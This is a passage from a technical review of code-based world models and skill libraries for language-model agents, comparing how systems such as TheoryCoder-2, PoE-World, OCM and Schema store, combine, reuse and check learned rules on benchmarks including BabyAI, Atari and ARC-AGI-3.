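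The transition function that Ahmed and colleagues print for BabyAI has different faults. It lets the agent walk onto a cell that contains a key, although objects block the way according to the prompt, and it lets the agent pick up a second key while holding the first, which MiniGrid does not allow. It also copies only the top level of the state, so when the planner tries out picking up a key, the code changes the original state too, unless the planner makes its own copy first. The fault that allows a second pickup can go unnoticed in a level with one key, but in a level with two, the planner could produce a plan that the game rejects. An agent that stored the function and reused it would still have this fault.

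### Using one model's library with another model

Stored knowledge can outlast one generation of language models only if a different model can use it. Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, tested whether another model could do so, using a method called ARISE. ARISE stores subroutines rather than world models. Each subroutine describes a recurring reasoning step in ordinary language, such as working out where a character believes an object is. To build the library, ARISE collects an agent's successful attempts, has a language model sort their steps into categories, and writes a subroutine for each of the most frequent categories, usually up to five. When the agent calls a subroutine, a separate language model call carries it out.

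Lei and colleagues built libraries with Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave them unchanged to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. On all five tasks, Flash-Lite was more accurate with these libraries than a ReAct agent running on the same model without a library. The gains ranged from 10.7 percentage points (assigning people to jobs) to 32.8 points (checking basketball contracts against league rules). This comparison does not show whether Flash-Lite would have done better with a library of its own.

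It also doesn't separate the effect of the library's content from that of the extra calls. Lei and colleagues ran another experiment, on Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, that replaced the stored descriptions with one generic instruction. Average accuracy fell from 78.4% to 67.7%, slightly below the plain ReAct agent, so the content mattered overall. But on the basketball task, which had the largest gain from transfer, the generic instruction scored 72.7% and the real library 71.2%. A good part of that gain may therefore come from the extra calls, which give the model more room to reason.

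ARISE also reuses its library for a different purpose than TheoryCoder-2 does. The library raised accuracy, but it also raised costs, because every use of a subroutine calls the language model again. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, learning and testing cost an average of $3.63 per task, against $1.03 for the ReAct agent. When Lei and colleagues rewrote the subroutines as Python functions, accuracy dropped in nine of ten comparisons. Those functions searched stories and rulebooks for keywords, which is a poor substitute for reading them. The result is weak evidence about doors and keys, whose rules a short program can express exactly. In the grid worlds, code needs fewer tokens. On the first combined level, TheoryCoder-2 used 1,961 tokens with code, while a version that kept its abstractions and plans in ordinary language used 54,277.

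*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests sharing actual code between models in robotics. Its agents write programs that control a robot arm and save useful routines for later tasks. On 105 cluttered tabletop tasks in a simulator, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without a library, 42.4% with the library it had written itself, 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5, and 55.7% with one written by Kimi K3. This is a better test than the one for ARISE because the model and tasks stay the same and the comparison includes both no library and the model's own.

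The libraries' contents explain at least part of the difference. Kimi K3 had stored general routines for gripping, while GPT-5.6 Sol had mostly stored recipes for locating particular objects. In the failures that Wang and colleagues inspected, GPT-5.6 Sol reused thresholds and offsets from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they had failed in a new scene. A world model has the same problem if it stores "the door in column four opens" instead of a rule for doors.

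### Stored functions that go unused

An agent can build a large library and almost never reuse what is in it. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two systems whose designers had reported better results in mathematics. The first, LEGO-Prover, has a language model write formal proofs and store lemmas, small proven statements that could help with later theorems. It learned over 20,000 lemmas across four test runs. Only 1,233 of them were in the language model's prompt during a final, successful attempt, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. A search for just the lemmas' names found six cases of reuse, each of a different lemma.

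The second system, TroVE, writes Python programs to answer competition problems. After 3,201 questions, its libraries held 15 functions, only two of which were successfully reused. A test for perfect squares served in one further correct solution and a test for prime numbers in two. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues removed the library but kept 15 attempts per question, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested.

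Most of these functions should never have entered a library under the description-length rule. But low reuse does not prove that the systems can't reuse functions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the competition problems have too little in common, apart from operations that Python's standard libraries already cover. If so, the systems are right to ignore the library.

A language model might also learn from a stored lemma without copying it. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, looked for this in LEGO-Prover by measuring how much of a lemma one would have to delete or replace to find it in a proof. Lemmas in the prompt did leave traces in the resulting proof, but they were no more likely to leave traces in two different proofs than lemmas the model had never seen. The system broke individual problems into parts, which can help, but it did not build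 up knowledge that carried over to other problems.

LEGO-Prover's advantage over a simpler method, which only prompts the model for a proof, disappeared when both had the same computing budget. With GPT-4o and 50 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of problems, against 23.1% for the simpler method. But each of its attempts used about six times as much computation, mostly to create and improve lemmas. With an equal budget, it could make only nine attempts per problem and solved 23.8%, which is within the margin of error of the simpler method's score. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, on the full test set, the equal budget lowered LEGO-Prover's score from 25.8% to 17.5%, against 35.9% for the simpler method.

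Sesterhenn and colleagues found the same pattern in TroVE. In the original comparison, TroVE scored 20% and direct prompting 12%. When direct prompting also received 15 calls per question, it scored 24%. They corrected an error in how TroVE chose among its answers, which raised its score to 25%, but the one-point advantage was not statistically significant. They also cite 2024 work by Li and Ellis, in which fine-tuning a language model and sampling from it repeatedly beat LILO.

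These findings don't necessarily apply to TheoryCoder-2. A language model can write a proof without using the lemmas in its prompt, but TheoryCoder-2's planner, Fast Downward, can build a plan only from the operators in the domain file, so every plan on a combined level uses the library. Keys and doors also recur in BabyAI by design. The mathematics studies used older models, none more recent than o3-mini.

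Some newer agents do reuse what they store. In the robot experiments, Claude Opus 5 imported 202 different routines 660 times across half of the tabletop tasks. It had written one of these, a routine for gripping a bowl by its rim, in a different simulator, and 66 later programs imported it. *SkillAny* (2026) describes a web agent that called stored skills in 31% to 56% of its steps, depending on the site. Weaker models used their libraries less. Among the robot agents, DeepSeek V4 Flash imported library code in only 20% of its tabletop programs, and Gemini 3.6 Flash called most of its routines just once.

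### What a fair test has to count

Counting calls shows that an agent uses its library, and it is still possible that the agent would have done as well without one. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, treats the matter as an investment: the savings in later tasks must justify the cost of building, accessing and managing the stored procedures. For a world-model library this gives a simple condition:

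```
number of uses × saving per use  >  cost of building
                                    + cost of looking up
                                    + cost of checking and repairing
```

The tokens counted for building a library have to include those used on functions that the agent stored and never used, and on earlier tasks that it did only for practice. Counting these reduces TheoryCoder-2's saving on the first combined level from more than 95% to 2%. Looking up a function also takes more tokens as the library grows, because a language model has to read the candidates before it can choose among them. For an agent that learns by acting, evaluations should also report how many actions in the environment were saved, which matters more than tokens if each action wears out a robot.

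How much each use of a library saves depends on what it is compared with. An agent without a library should get the same total budget and be allowed to spend it on several fresh attempts, keeping the best. Wang and colleagues ran this control with three attempts, each given a third of the time. The short attempts did as well as one long session when the model usually succeeded early, and much worse when it needed more time to succeed than a short attempt allowed.

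An agent can also keep its past experience in context without building a library. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequences of 100 tasks in fields such as law and finance. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise skill documents. In a control condition, it kept the earlier tasks and feedback in its context but wrote no skills. Averaged over two models and three fields, the reward was 0.47 for agents that started each task afresh and 0.57 with either the retained context or the skill library. Explicit skills helped with repeatable procedures and strict output formats, while retained context was often better for open-ended tasks. For a code world model, the matching control would keep the replay buffer and old programs in the prompt and let the language model pick out what is useful. Neither the TheoryCoder-2 experiment nor the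 WorldCoder experiment includes this control.

The benefit of a library also depended on how often the model succeeded without it. Across the robot experiments, the library added an average of 12.0 percentage points where a model's success rate without it was between 30% and 80%. It added 0.9 points above that range and 3.0 points below it. Strong models had little left to gain, and weak ones rarely reused what they had saved. Libraries would therefore look useless in a test on tasks that the model nearly always solves, and they might also look useless if the model can barely do the tasks.

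Reuse can also do harm, which an average over successful uses hides. One robot agent wrote a function to check whether it had placed an object correctly, and stored the function's results as fact. The function reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. That run scored 4.6% overall, while two runs with the same setup but without the faulty function scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Scores vary so much between runs that a single run is weak evidence. Even without such an obvious fault, two runs of the same model with a library differed by 20.9 points.

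The TheoryCoder-2 experiment meets some of these demands. It counts the resources used on the early levels, compares the agent with a copy that has no stored code, and uses a planner that cannot bypass the library. However, it does not repeat the runs in a way that would show how much the results vary, and all of its later BabyAI levels need exactly the operators the agent has just learned. A harder test would include some levels where most of the library is irrelevant and others where a stored operator is no longer correct.

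## Can rules learned separately be combined into one world model?

TheoryCoder-2's planner combines stored operators by putting them in sequence, such as picking up a key and then unlocking a door. Combining rules is harder when several apply at once. If a video game character jumps off a conveyor belt towards an enemy, rules about jumping, belts and enemies all affect the next frame.

PoE-World has a language model write many small programs and multiplies their predictions. Object-Centric Environment Modeling (OCM) instead makes every rule use the same definitions of objects. In their designers' tests, both did better than a single program. But those tests did not reverse any rules, and neither method guarantees that the rules it combines won't contradict each other.

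### Rules for pairs of objects

An older approach restricts the form a rule can take. In 2013, Schaul, in *A Video Game Description Language for Model-based or Interactive Learning*, presented a notation for two-dimensional games, VGDL, in which each rule names two classes of object and the effect of a collision between them. His version of *The Legend of Zelda* includes these lines:

```
nokey goal   > stepBack
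goal withkey > killSprite
nokey key    > transformTo stype=withkey
```

A player without the key bounces off the goal. Touching the key turns that player into one with the key. A player with the key removes the goal on contact, which wins the game.

Such rules are easy to combine because each covers its own pair of classes. Ten classes form at most 55 pairs, counting collisions between two objects of the same class, and an eleventh class adds at most 11 more without affecting the rest. If several rules apply at once, the game engine triggers their interactions in the order in which the description lists them, as Perez-Liebana explains in *VGDL and the GVGAI Framework*.

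*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) presents EMPA, an agent that learns models in a subset of this notation by playing. It looks for the description that best explains what it has seen, and it deliberately brings together objects it has not yet seen touch. On 79 of 90 games, its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of that of human players. With ten classes, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions, but all of them draw on a list of effects that people wrote in advance. PoE-World and OCM let a language model write rules in Python, so the rules are not limited to such a list, but they also lack the common form that made EMPA's rules easy to combine.

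### Multiplying predictions

PoE stands for "product of experts", where each expert is a small program. For one feature of one object, such as the player's horizontal speed, PoE-World combines n programs like this:

```
p(v | history) = p₁(v | history)^θ₁ × p₂(v | history)^θ₂ × … × pₙ(v | history)^θₙ  /  Z
```

Here v is a possible next value of the feature, and the history contains all observations and actions so far. Each program i gives v a probability pᵢ and has a weight θᵢ. Z is the sum of the products over all possible values, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model treats features as independent given the history, so it can do this calculation for each feature separately.

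Suppose two programs disagree about whether an enemy will move left or right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| First program, weight 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second program, weight 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Product | 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072 | 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.098 |
| After dividing by 0.170 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The second program has the larger weight, so the combined model slightly favours right. Removing that program or setting its weight to 0 returns the prediction to 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, without any change to the first program's code. This prediction may still be poor, because the agent chose the first program's weight while the second was present.

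Removing a program does not always remove its rule, because another program may contain the same rule. Suppose two programs share a rule, and each gives left a probability of 0.8 and has a weight of 0.5. Their weighted product also gives left a probability of 0.8. Deleting one program lowers this to 0.67, so the rule is weaker but still affects the prediction.

The language model, GPT-4o, writes ordinary deterministic Python, for example a function that sets the player's vertical speed to −6 if the player is on a platform and the action is "fire". PoE-World turns this into a probability distribution with a peak at −6 and a small probability for every other value. If the condition is false, or the program does not set a feature, PoE-World gives every value the same probability. Equal probabilities cancel out in the formula, so a rule about ladders has no influence when the player is not touching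 one.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues then choose the weights that make the recorded transitions most probable, with a penalty on large weights, and delete every program whose weight falls below 0.01. The agent repeats this process as it collects more observations. This can remove a wrong guess by the language model without anyone having to rewrite the other programs.

### PoE-World on Atari games

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games. In *Pong*, the player and an opponent hit a ball back and forth until one has 21 points. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a room with ladders, a rope and a moving skull to collect a key worth 100 points. For each game, the agent started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, which showed how objects behave but not how to succeed.

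They also built an altered version of each game. Pong-Alt has three balls and three opponents. Montezuma-Alt stacks three copies of the lower part of the room, two of them mirrored, so the player has to jump over more skulls and climb more ladders. The agent received no new demonstrations for these versions.

| Agent | Pong | Pong-Alt | Montezuma | Montezuma-Alt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
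| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder's model with PoE-World's planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

The Pong scores are the player's points minus the opponents', so PoE-World lost an average game about 21 to 9, and about 21 to 7 in the altered version. It was the best agent with little data, but PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World was the only agent to get the key in either version.

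The altered games have more objects in new places but no new rules, so they test whether learned rules still work in a new layout. PoE-World's programs are well suited to this because they loop over all objects of a type, so a rule for one ball also covers three. However, the scores do not show how well the original programs would have done without revision, because the agent could take up to 3,000 further steps before evaluation.

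The perfect scores in Montezuma's Revenge also do not reflect the many failed planning attempts, as only 5 of 9 succeeded in the original version and 4 of 9 in the altered one. Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran the planner three times on each initial model and counted the repeated runs as part of training, so the 100 in the table appears to be the best of several attempts.

Part of PoE-World's success came from learned constraints that are separate from the predictions it multiplies together. Multiplying approximate predictions can produce impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet are inside a conveyor belt. One constraint prevents this by requiring the feet to line up with the top of the belt. Without the constraints, planning succeeded only 2 times out of 9 in each version of the game, although the share of correctly predicted observations barely changed (in the original game, it was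 31% with the constraints and 30% without).

WorldCoder's model predicted only 10% of observations correctly in the same test. Its program had fewer than 100 lines, against more than 4,000 for PoE-World. The program let the player fly around the room and included bullets that do not exist in the game. Both methods had the same $20 budget and the same planner, so this is good evidence that many small programs are easier to learn than one large one. It is weaker evidence that the programs would transfer to other games, because Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to manually repair the object-detection software for each game.

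### Later tests of the product

In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) kept the weighted product but gave each rule an explicit precondition and a narrow effect, such as a change in the player's health. The prediction for each feature uses only the rules that predict that feature and whose preconditions hold. The team tested its method, OneLife, on a version of Crafter, a survival game with zombies, tools and many random events. The model had to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, the rest of which broke the game's rules.

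OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time. The same procedure for writing rules scored 10.8% with PoE-World's method of fitting weights and 13.0% with no fitting, so poorly fitted weights can evidently be worse than unfitted ones. Random guessing scored 8.5%, and WorldCoder, which assumes a deterministic world, scored 0%. Even OneLife usually ranked an illegal state above the true one, but it identified the better of two plans in all three scenarios that Khan and colleagues tried.

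Khan and colleagues say PoE-World's weakness comes from irrelevant programs, which add noise by giving every value the same probability. That explanation is incomplete, because equal probabilities cancel out in PoE-World's formula. The noise more likely comes from programs that predict specific values for features they model badly, or from the fitting.

Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, argue against combining rules as a product at all. They want a single program with an explicit order of priority, much like the ordered lines in VGDL, to handle cases such as a player touching a ladder, a platform and an enemy at once. On Montezuma's Revenge, with Qwen3-Coder as the planner, their program predicted the player's exact position after the chosen action 48.7% of the time, against 0.3% for PoE-World. The measure is strict because the planner holds each action for eight frames,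 and one early error can put the final position off by a pixel.

Both models helped the planner reach five of eight subgoals, despite the large difference in their accuracy. Dong and colleagues used a language model as the planner because PoE-World's own planner did not finish in the time available, so the comparison leaves out part of the original agent. Their program also had the advantage of a file describing the game's objects, actions and walls. Averaged over five planners, the program was far more accurate than PoE-World in the shooting game *Assault* (91% against 36%) but only slightly more accurate in *Skiing* (27% against 24%). A priority order plausibly helps, but these results do not isolate its effect.

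### Sharing definitions of objects

OCM, which *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) introduces, divides an agent's knowledge into two kinds of code. Object classes describe what things are and how they behave, for instance that a closed container must be open before its contents are accessible. Procedure files record how to use such mechanisms in a task. Each procedure must import the object classes it needs and may not define its own version of them. A simplified example for the corridor could be:

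```python
# object_knowledge.py
class Door:
    def opens_for(self, has_key):
        return has_key

# procedural_knowledge/pass_door.py
from object_knowledge import Door

def can_pass(door, has_key):
    return door.opens_for(has_key)

def __verify__():
    assert can_pass(Door(), has_key=True)
```

After each episode, a language model plans what to learn, reads the existing code that the plan affects, and writes new classes or procedures. A new definition replaces any old one with the same name. OCM then applies a commit test to the whole library:

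```
commit the update only if every procedure file, old or new,
runs without error on the updated object classes
```

If any file fails, the language model gets the error and tries again, up to three attempts in all. Every procedure file must include a short self-test like `__verify__` above. If an update renamed `opens_for` without changing the procedure, the self-test would crash on the old call and the update would fail.

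Unlike the other agents here, OCM doesn't use a planner to run the classes forward and compare possible futures. Its language model receives a list of classes and functions, can request some of the source code, and then chooses an action itself. Although the library is executable, it serves more as a reference for the language model than as a transition function.

The experiments used GPT-4.1-mini on three sets of text-based tasks: 149 simple science experiments from ScienceWorld, 134 household chores from ALFWorld, and 117 crafting problems from PlanCraft. Each agent worked through the tasks in order and could learn after each one. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

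| Agent | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | PlanCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no stored experience | 20.8 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| Reflexion, one retry per task | 32.2 | 30.6 | 47.0 |
| AWM, stored workflows | 33.6 | 37.3 | 29.9 |
| ExpeL, lessons in ordinary language | 30.2 | 60.1 | 36.8 |
| WorldCoder, adapted | 24.2 | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| OCM | 34.8 | 41.7 | 49.6 |

OCM did best on two of the three benchmarks, but it led the next agent by about two tasks in ScienceWorld and three in PlanCraft. On ALFWorld, ExpeL, which stores no code, solved about 25 more chores than OCM. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* suggests that written lessons may be enough for household routines. ExpeL also retrieves the two most similar past episodes, and because ALFWorld repeats a few types of chore, these may be almost usable as plans.

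The WorldCoder figures come from a modified version of Tang and colleagues' agent, because the original could not reliably learn transition and reward functions in these partly hidden environments. In the modified version, the language model wrote both functions after each episode, and they were added to the prompt for later episodes. This version solved fewer chores than ReAct. The comparison shows that code pasted into a prompt helps more when it has OCM's structure, but it does not show how OCM would compare with a world model that a planner can run.

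The clearest evidence for the commit test is that removing it lowered OCM's success rate on PlanCraft from 49.6% to 39.3%, or from 58 tasks to 46, which is below ReAct's 48. OCM solved only six fewer tasks without any object classes and five fewer without any procedures. If the gap with ReAct holds up in repeated runs, a library with unchecked updates can be worse than no library.

### How combined rules fail

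Two rules can predict different results for the same event. In the reversed corridor, where a key now keeps the door shut, an agent might have an old program that predicts the door will open and a new one that predicts it will not. PoE-World can keep both because it only has to find the weights that best fit the records. With ten old successes and ten new failures, the best fit is a 50% chance that the door opens, so the model represents a permanent rule change as randomness.

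A planner using that model would keep trying the door. From in front of the door, going around takes 8 actions, while going through takes 3 actions plus however many toggles the door needs. With a 50% chance per toggle, the predicted average is two toggles, so going through takes 5 actions in total. The predicted route through the door stays shorter until the chance falls to 20%, which takes 40 failures against the 10 old successes. These figures are calculated for the corridor and assume that the weights reproduce the recorded frequencies. Piriyakulkij and colleagues did not test a reversed rule.

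OCM handles the same change differently, and its commit test can block a correct update. Suppose the language model correctly changes `opens_for` to return `not has_key`. The self-test in the old procedure still checks that the door opens for an agent with a key, so the test fails and OCM rejects the update. The language model has to identify the procedure as out of date too and replace it together with `opens_for`.

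Other conflicts arise because a rule leaves out a condition that did not matter when the agent learned it. In an empty room, "forward moves the agent one cell" is always true. Once the agent also learns that closed doors block the way, both rules apply in front of a door. If each rule assigns its own prediction a probability of 0.9 and the rules have equal weights, the model predicts a 50% chance of walking through the closed door. Doubling the door rule's weight lowers this to 10% and changes nothing in open space, where that rule has no effect. Weights can therefore make an exception override a general rule, but only after the agent has recorded enough collisions with doors to fit the weights.

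Differences in names can disable a rule without causing an error. PoE-World's programs look up objects by type, so a rule about touching a "skull" finds nothing in a game whose object detector labels the same thing "enemy". The rule's loop never runs, the program gives every value the same probability, and the model omits the danger. Shared classes reduce this risk in OCM, but two procedures can still interpret the same field differently. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* prints object code in which an object with no location counts as being in the agent's inventory, and new objects have no location by default. So a procedure that leaves an unknown location blank would create an object that the agent seems to be carrying.

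Code can also pass the commit test and still be wrong. One procedure printed in the paper is supposed to measure a substance's melting point and choose a box according to whether it is above a threshold. The code compares the substance's current temperature with the threshold without heating it, and uses 10 degrees if the only information available is that the substance is solid. In the paper's example task, the threshold was 200 degrees and the correct choice was the blue box, but a planner that relied on the code would have chosen the orange one for the cold solid. The agent succeeded because the language model treated the procedure as advice, heated the substance in an oven and measured 390 degrees. OCM's test could not have detected the error because it does not compare the code's predictions with recorded episodes.

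## How does an agent notice that reused code is wrong?

Schema, a coding agent from September 2026, compares its program's predictions with what it has observed, which OCM does not do. After revising its program, Schema can replay its whole interaction history through the new version. While carrying out a plan, it compares each outcome with the program's prediction and stops at the first difference. Both checks expose mistakes in old code, but neither determines what to do about a rule that used to be right.

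### Replaying the history

Schema's program predicts the next observation from the current observation, the action and a memory of earlier events:

```
(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)
```

P is the program, o is an observation, a is an action, z is the memory, and a hat marks a prediction. The memory lets the program predict different outcomes for two screens that look the same, for instance when the agent has already used up something on one of them.

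*Schema* defines consistency with the history H through the set M of steps that the program gets wrong:

```
M(P, H) = { i : P's prediction for step i differs from the recorded outcome }

P is consistent with H   if and only if   M(P, H) is empty
```

At each step, the program receives the recorded observation rather than its own previous prediction, so one wrongly predicted screen doesn't necessarily make all the later predictions wrong. The comparison includes whether the step completed or failed the level.

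This is close to WorldCoder's data-fit condition, which WorldCoder's loop enforces before every action. In Schema, the language model decides when to run the replay. The model can test a draft before adopting it, and it can act on a program that still has mismatches. In one example from LS20, a public ARC-AGI-3 game, the replay matched 138 of 139 transitions. In the remaining transition, a tile had unexpectedly turned a carried key from orange to blue. After a revision, all 139 matched.

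The replay is most useful when a repair for a new level breaks the rules for an old one. In the game AR25, the player moves shapes and mirror axes until the shapes and their reflections cover the targets. The program has to work out which object is selected. On level 3, a target hid the selection marker, and a version of the agent without the replay tool rewrote the code that identifies the selected object. The program's predictions for that level improved, but it went from matching 42 of 43 transitions in the whole history (97.7%) to matching 30 of 46 (65.2%).

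Nearly all the errors were in the first level, where the program had reproduced all 16 transitions and now reproduced only one of them. It reproduced 29 of the 30 transitions recorded since, so an agent that tested only recent transitions would have had little reason to suspect the program was wrong. Later revisions added another error, in which a reflection moved two cells instead of one. The full system's final program for AR25 reproduced 267 of 268 transitions.

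### Stopping a plan at the first surprise

A replay can only test the code against what the agent has already seen. In level 2 of LS20, the agent has to rotate a symbol and carry it to a goal on a limited energy supply, which it can refill at yellow stations. A version of Schema that made no checks while acting assumed the stations were reusable and committed to a 43-action plan that returned to one it had already used.

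The first action was enough to show that the plan was wrong. When the player stepped off the station, the program predicted that the station would still be there, but the screen showed bare floor. The version without prediction checks carried out the other 42 actions anyway, went back to the spent station and ran out of energy before it changed the rule. The full system drops the rest of a plan after one wrong prediction and returns control to the language model. As long as the predictions are right, it continues without calling the language model. Across the ten games in the experiment, the version without these checks took 58% of its actions after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

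The more a program predicts, the more such errors a check can catch. A program that tracked only the player's position would have been right about that first step. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) includes an explicit rule that nothing else changes, and tests a frozen set of rules on ARC-AGI-3 transitions that were not used to write them. In one group of tests, every transition broke the rules, because clicks changed 110 or 146 cells and the rules allowed for 38. But if a program predicts everything, a wrong prediction about a decorative detail would interrupt a sound plan.

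### How much the checks contribute

ARC-AGI-3 scores agents by how efficiently they play compared with people playing a game for the first time. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets a quarter of the credit for it, and later levels count for more. Schema's developers compared it on the 25 public games with the same language models running in Claude Code and Codex, ordinary coding tools that also let an agent keep notes and run programs.

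| Language model | Coding tool | Schema | Games completed with Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 |

The gain is large for every model. The models are unlikely to have memorised the games, because their training data ends before the games became public. But the developers ran this evaluation themselves, and it doesn't cover the games that ARC Prize withholds. Such scores are also not unique to Schema. Its paper lists 99.9% for the newer GPT-6 Astra on withheld games in one of ARC Prize's own test setups, and 62.7% in the standard one.

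The developers removed parts one at a time to find out which ones matter. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines (75 levels in total) and allowed 2,000 actions per game.

| Version | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% | |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% | 10.6 points |
| No planning tools | 59.2% | 13.7 points |
| Prose notes in place of a program | 58.8% | 14.1 points |
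| No checks during action | 52.4% | 20.5 points |

The results for individual games suggest some caution. The full system with the same language model averaged 84.8% on these ten games in the main evaluation, 11.9 points more than in this experiment. The limit of 2,000 actions does not explain the gap, because the main run completed its last level in each game well before reaching that limit. If the setups were otherwise the same, two runs of the full system can differ by more than the loss from removing the replay. The larger loss from removing the checks during action is harder to attribute to chance. For the replay, AR25 is better evidence than the average because it shows exactly which predictions failed.

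Accurate predictions don't guarantee efficient play, either. In level 5 of LS20, the version without planning tools started with a program that passed all 252 checks, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system.

### Carrying a checked program from level to level

An ARC-AGI-3 agent from May 2026 already had both kinds of check. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), a coding agent keeps one Python program for the length of a game. One verifier replays past attempts through the program. Another tests whether the planner can still find a way to complete the levels the agent has already solved, so it can catch a revision that keeps the predictions intact but breaks planning. A third tool executes plans and stops at the first mismatch, but the agent can bypass it and act on the game directly,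 which Schema's interface does not allow.

Between levels, and whenever progress stalls, the agent receives a prompt to simplify the program by replacing special cases with shared rules. This should make the code more reusable, because a rule written only for level two doesn't apply to level three. Simplifying can also introduce errors, so the agent is instructed to run a replay after every change.

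The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, scoring 58.12%, and 8 with GPT-5.4, scoring 41.29%. Each figure comes from one attempt per game, and service failures or usage limits cut several attempts short. On one game, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 only 57.80%. Since Schema used newer language models, its higher scores do not show that its design is better.

Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits too early to a wrong model and then keeps refining it. A replay may not reveal the error, because each refined model can fit the records even though its basic idea is wrong. Rodionov suggests keeping several competing models or choosing actions that could prove the current one false. In the later comparison of four agent versions, Rodionov prompted the agent at each new level to question its assumptions.

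*Tycho* (2026) describes a successful transfer in CD82, a game about painting a target pattern. Before the agent acted in a new level, its program matched all 38 scored transitions from the previous four levels, drew the new starting screen correctly and found a 13-action plan. In another game, TU93, the agent encountered an interaction that its program didn't cover. After a local repair, the program reproduced 168 transitions, 151 of them from earlier levels, so the new rule had not broken the old ones.

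Schema's other two benchmarks test reuse over longer periods. DiG-bench consists of text games with hidden rules and up to sixteen levels each. Using GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, Schema won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public games over three runs, against 8.7 for the same model without Schema's tools. At maximum effort, the scores were closer, at 20.3 and 18.0. On levels that both agents completed, Schema cost more at the start of a game but less at every level from the ninth to the fourteenth. This is consistent with early discoveries helping on later levels, but the evidence is indirect because only the longer games have a ninth level.

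MazeBench, a three-dimensional maze of 256 rooms with 100 gems to collect, offers a more direct example. Early in a 36-hour run, at action 2,629, Schema found that the player slides across ice until something blocks the way or the ice ends. It added the rule, made nine test moves that all came out as predicted, and replayed its entire history without a mismatch. Almost 25,000 actions later, it entered a new ice maze. It added the room's layout to the program and left all 58 existing functions and classes unchanged. A search then found a 38-action route to the gem, and every step went as predicted.

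By then the language model's context had overflowed at least 20 times, and each time the agent had to continue from a summary. The rule survived because it was in the program. After 20,673 actions Schema had 30 gems, compared with 23 for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, but each total comes from a single run. The ice maze also tested only a new layout, with the old physics.

### When old and new observations contradict each other

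Suppose the corridor agent has often opened a door with its key, and it now enters a corridor that looks the same but has a jammed door. When it toggles the door, nothing happens, and the check during action catches this at once. The replay helps less, because the old and new records contradict each other, as in the reversed corridor. In AR25, a sudden drop in agreement with the history meant that the revision was bad, but here a correct revision would cause the same kind of drop. The same conflict can arise when a person edits a rule that the old records support.

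Schema's memory lets a program fit both records, because the outcome can depend on what happened before. But it also permits a rule such as "doors stop opening after step 57", which passes the whole replay but doesn't help predict whether the next door will open.

There are three ways to resolve the conflict, and they change the condition that the program must meet:

```
discard old data:      T̂(s, a) = s′       for every record since the change
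tag by environment:    T̂(s, a, e) = s′    for every record, where e is the environment's label
add a variable:        T̂(s, a, v) = s′    for every record, where v is a property of the world
```

Discarding the old records is the simplest option and suits a permanent change, but it leaves the unchanged rules unchecked, as emptying a replay buffer does. Without the records from the first level, the faulty AR25 revision would have looked correct. Deleting only the records that contradict the new observation keeps the rest of the evidence, but the agent will have the wrong rule if it returns to the first corridor.

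Tagging the records keeps all of them and lets the program hold a separate door rule for each corridor, while the code for turning and walking still has to fit every record. A game's levels provide ready-made labels, and Schema can already retrieve its history by level. But if a door jams partway through a level, no label marks the change. Tags also don't help with a third corridor, because the program has no rule for a label it has never seen. They also make it easy to hide mistakes. For example, the AR25 agent could have kept its faulty selection rule for level 3 only, and the replay would have passed.

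A variable can explain why the two doors behave differently. If jammed doors are rusty, a rule that checks for rust fits both corridors and predicts what will happen in the third. An agent in *OPINE-World* (2026) found a similar distinction in an ARC-AGI-3 game with two coloured legends. Solving the pattern in one legend shrank an object, and solving the pattern in the other fired a projectile. The agent concluded in its log that the reaction is "keyed by legend color, NOT level", which a tag for each level would not have captured.

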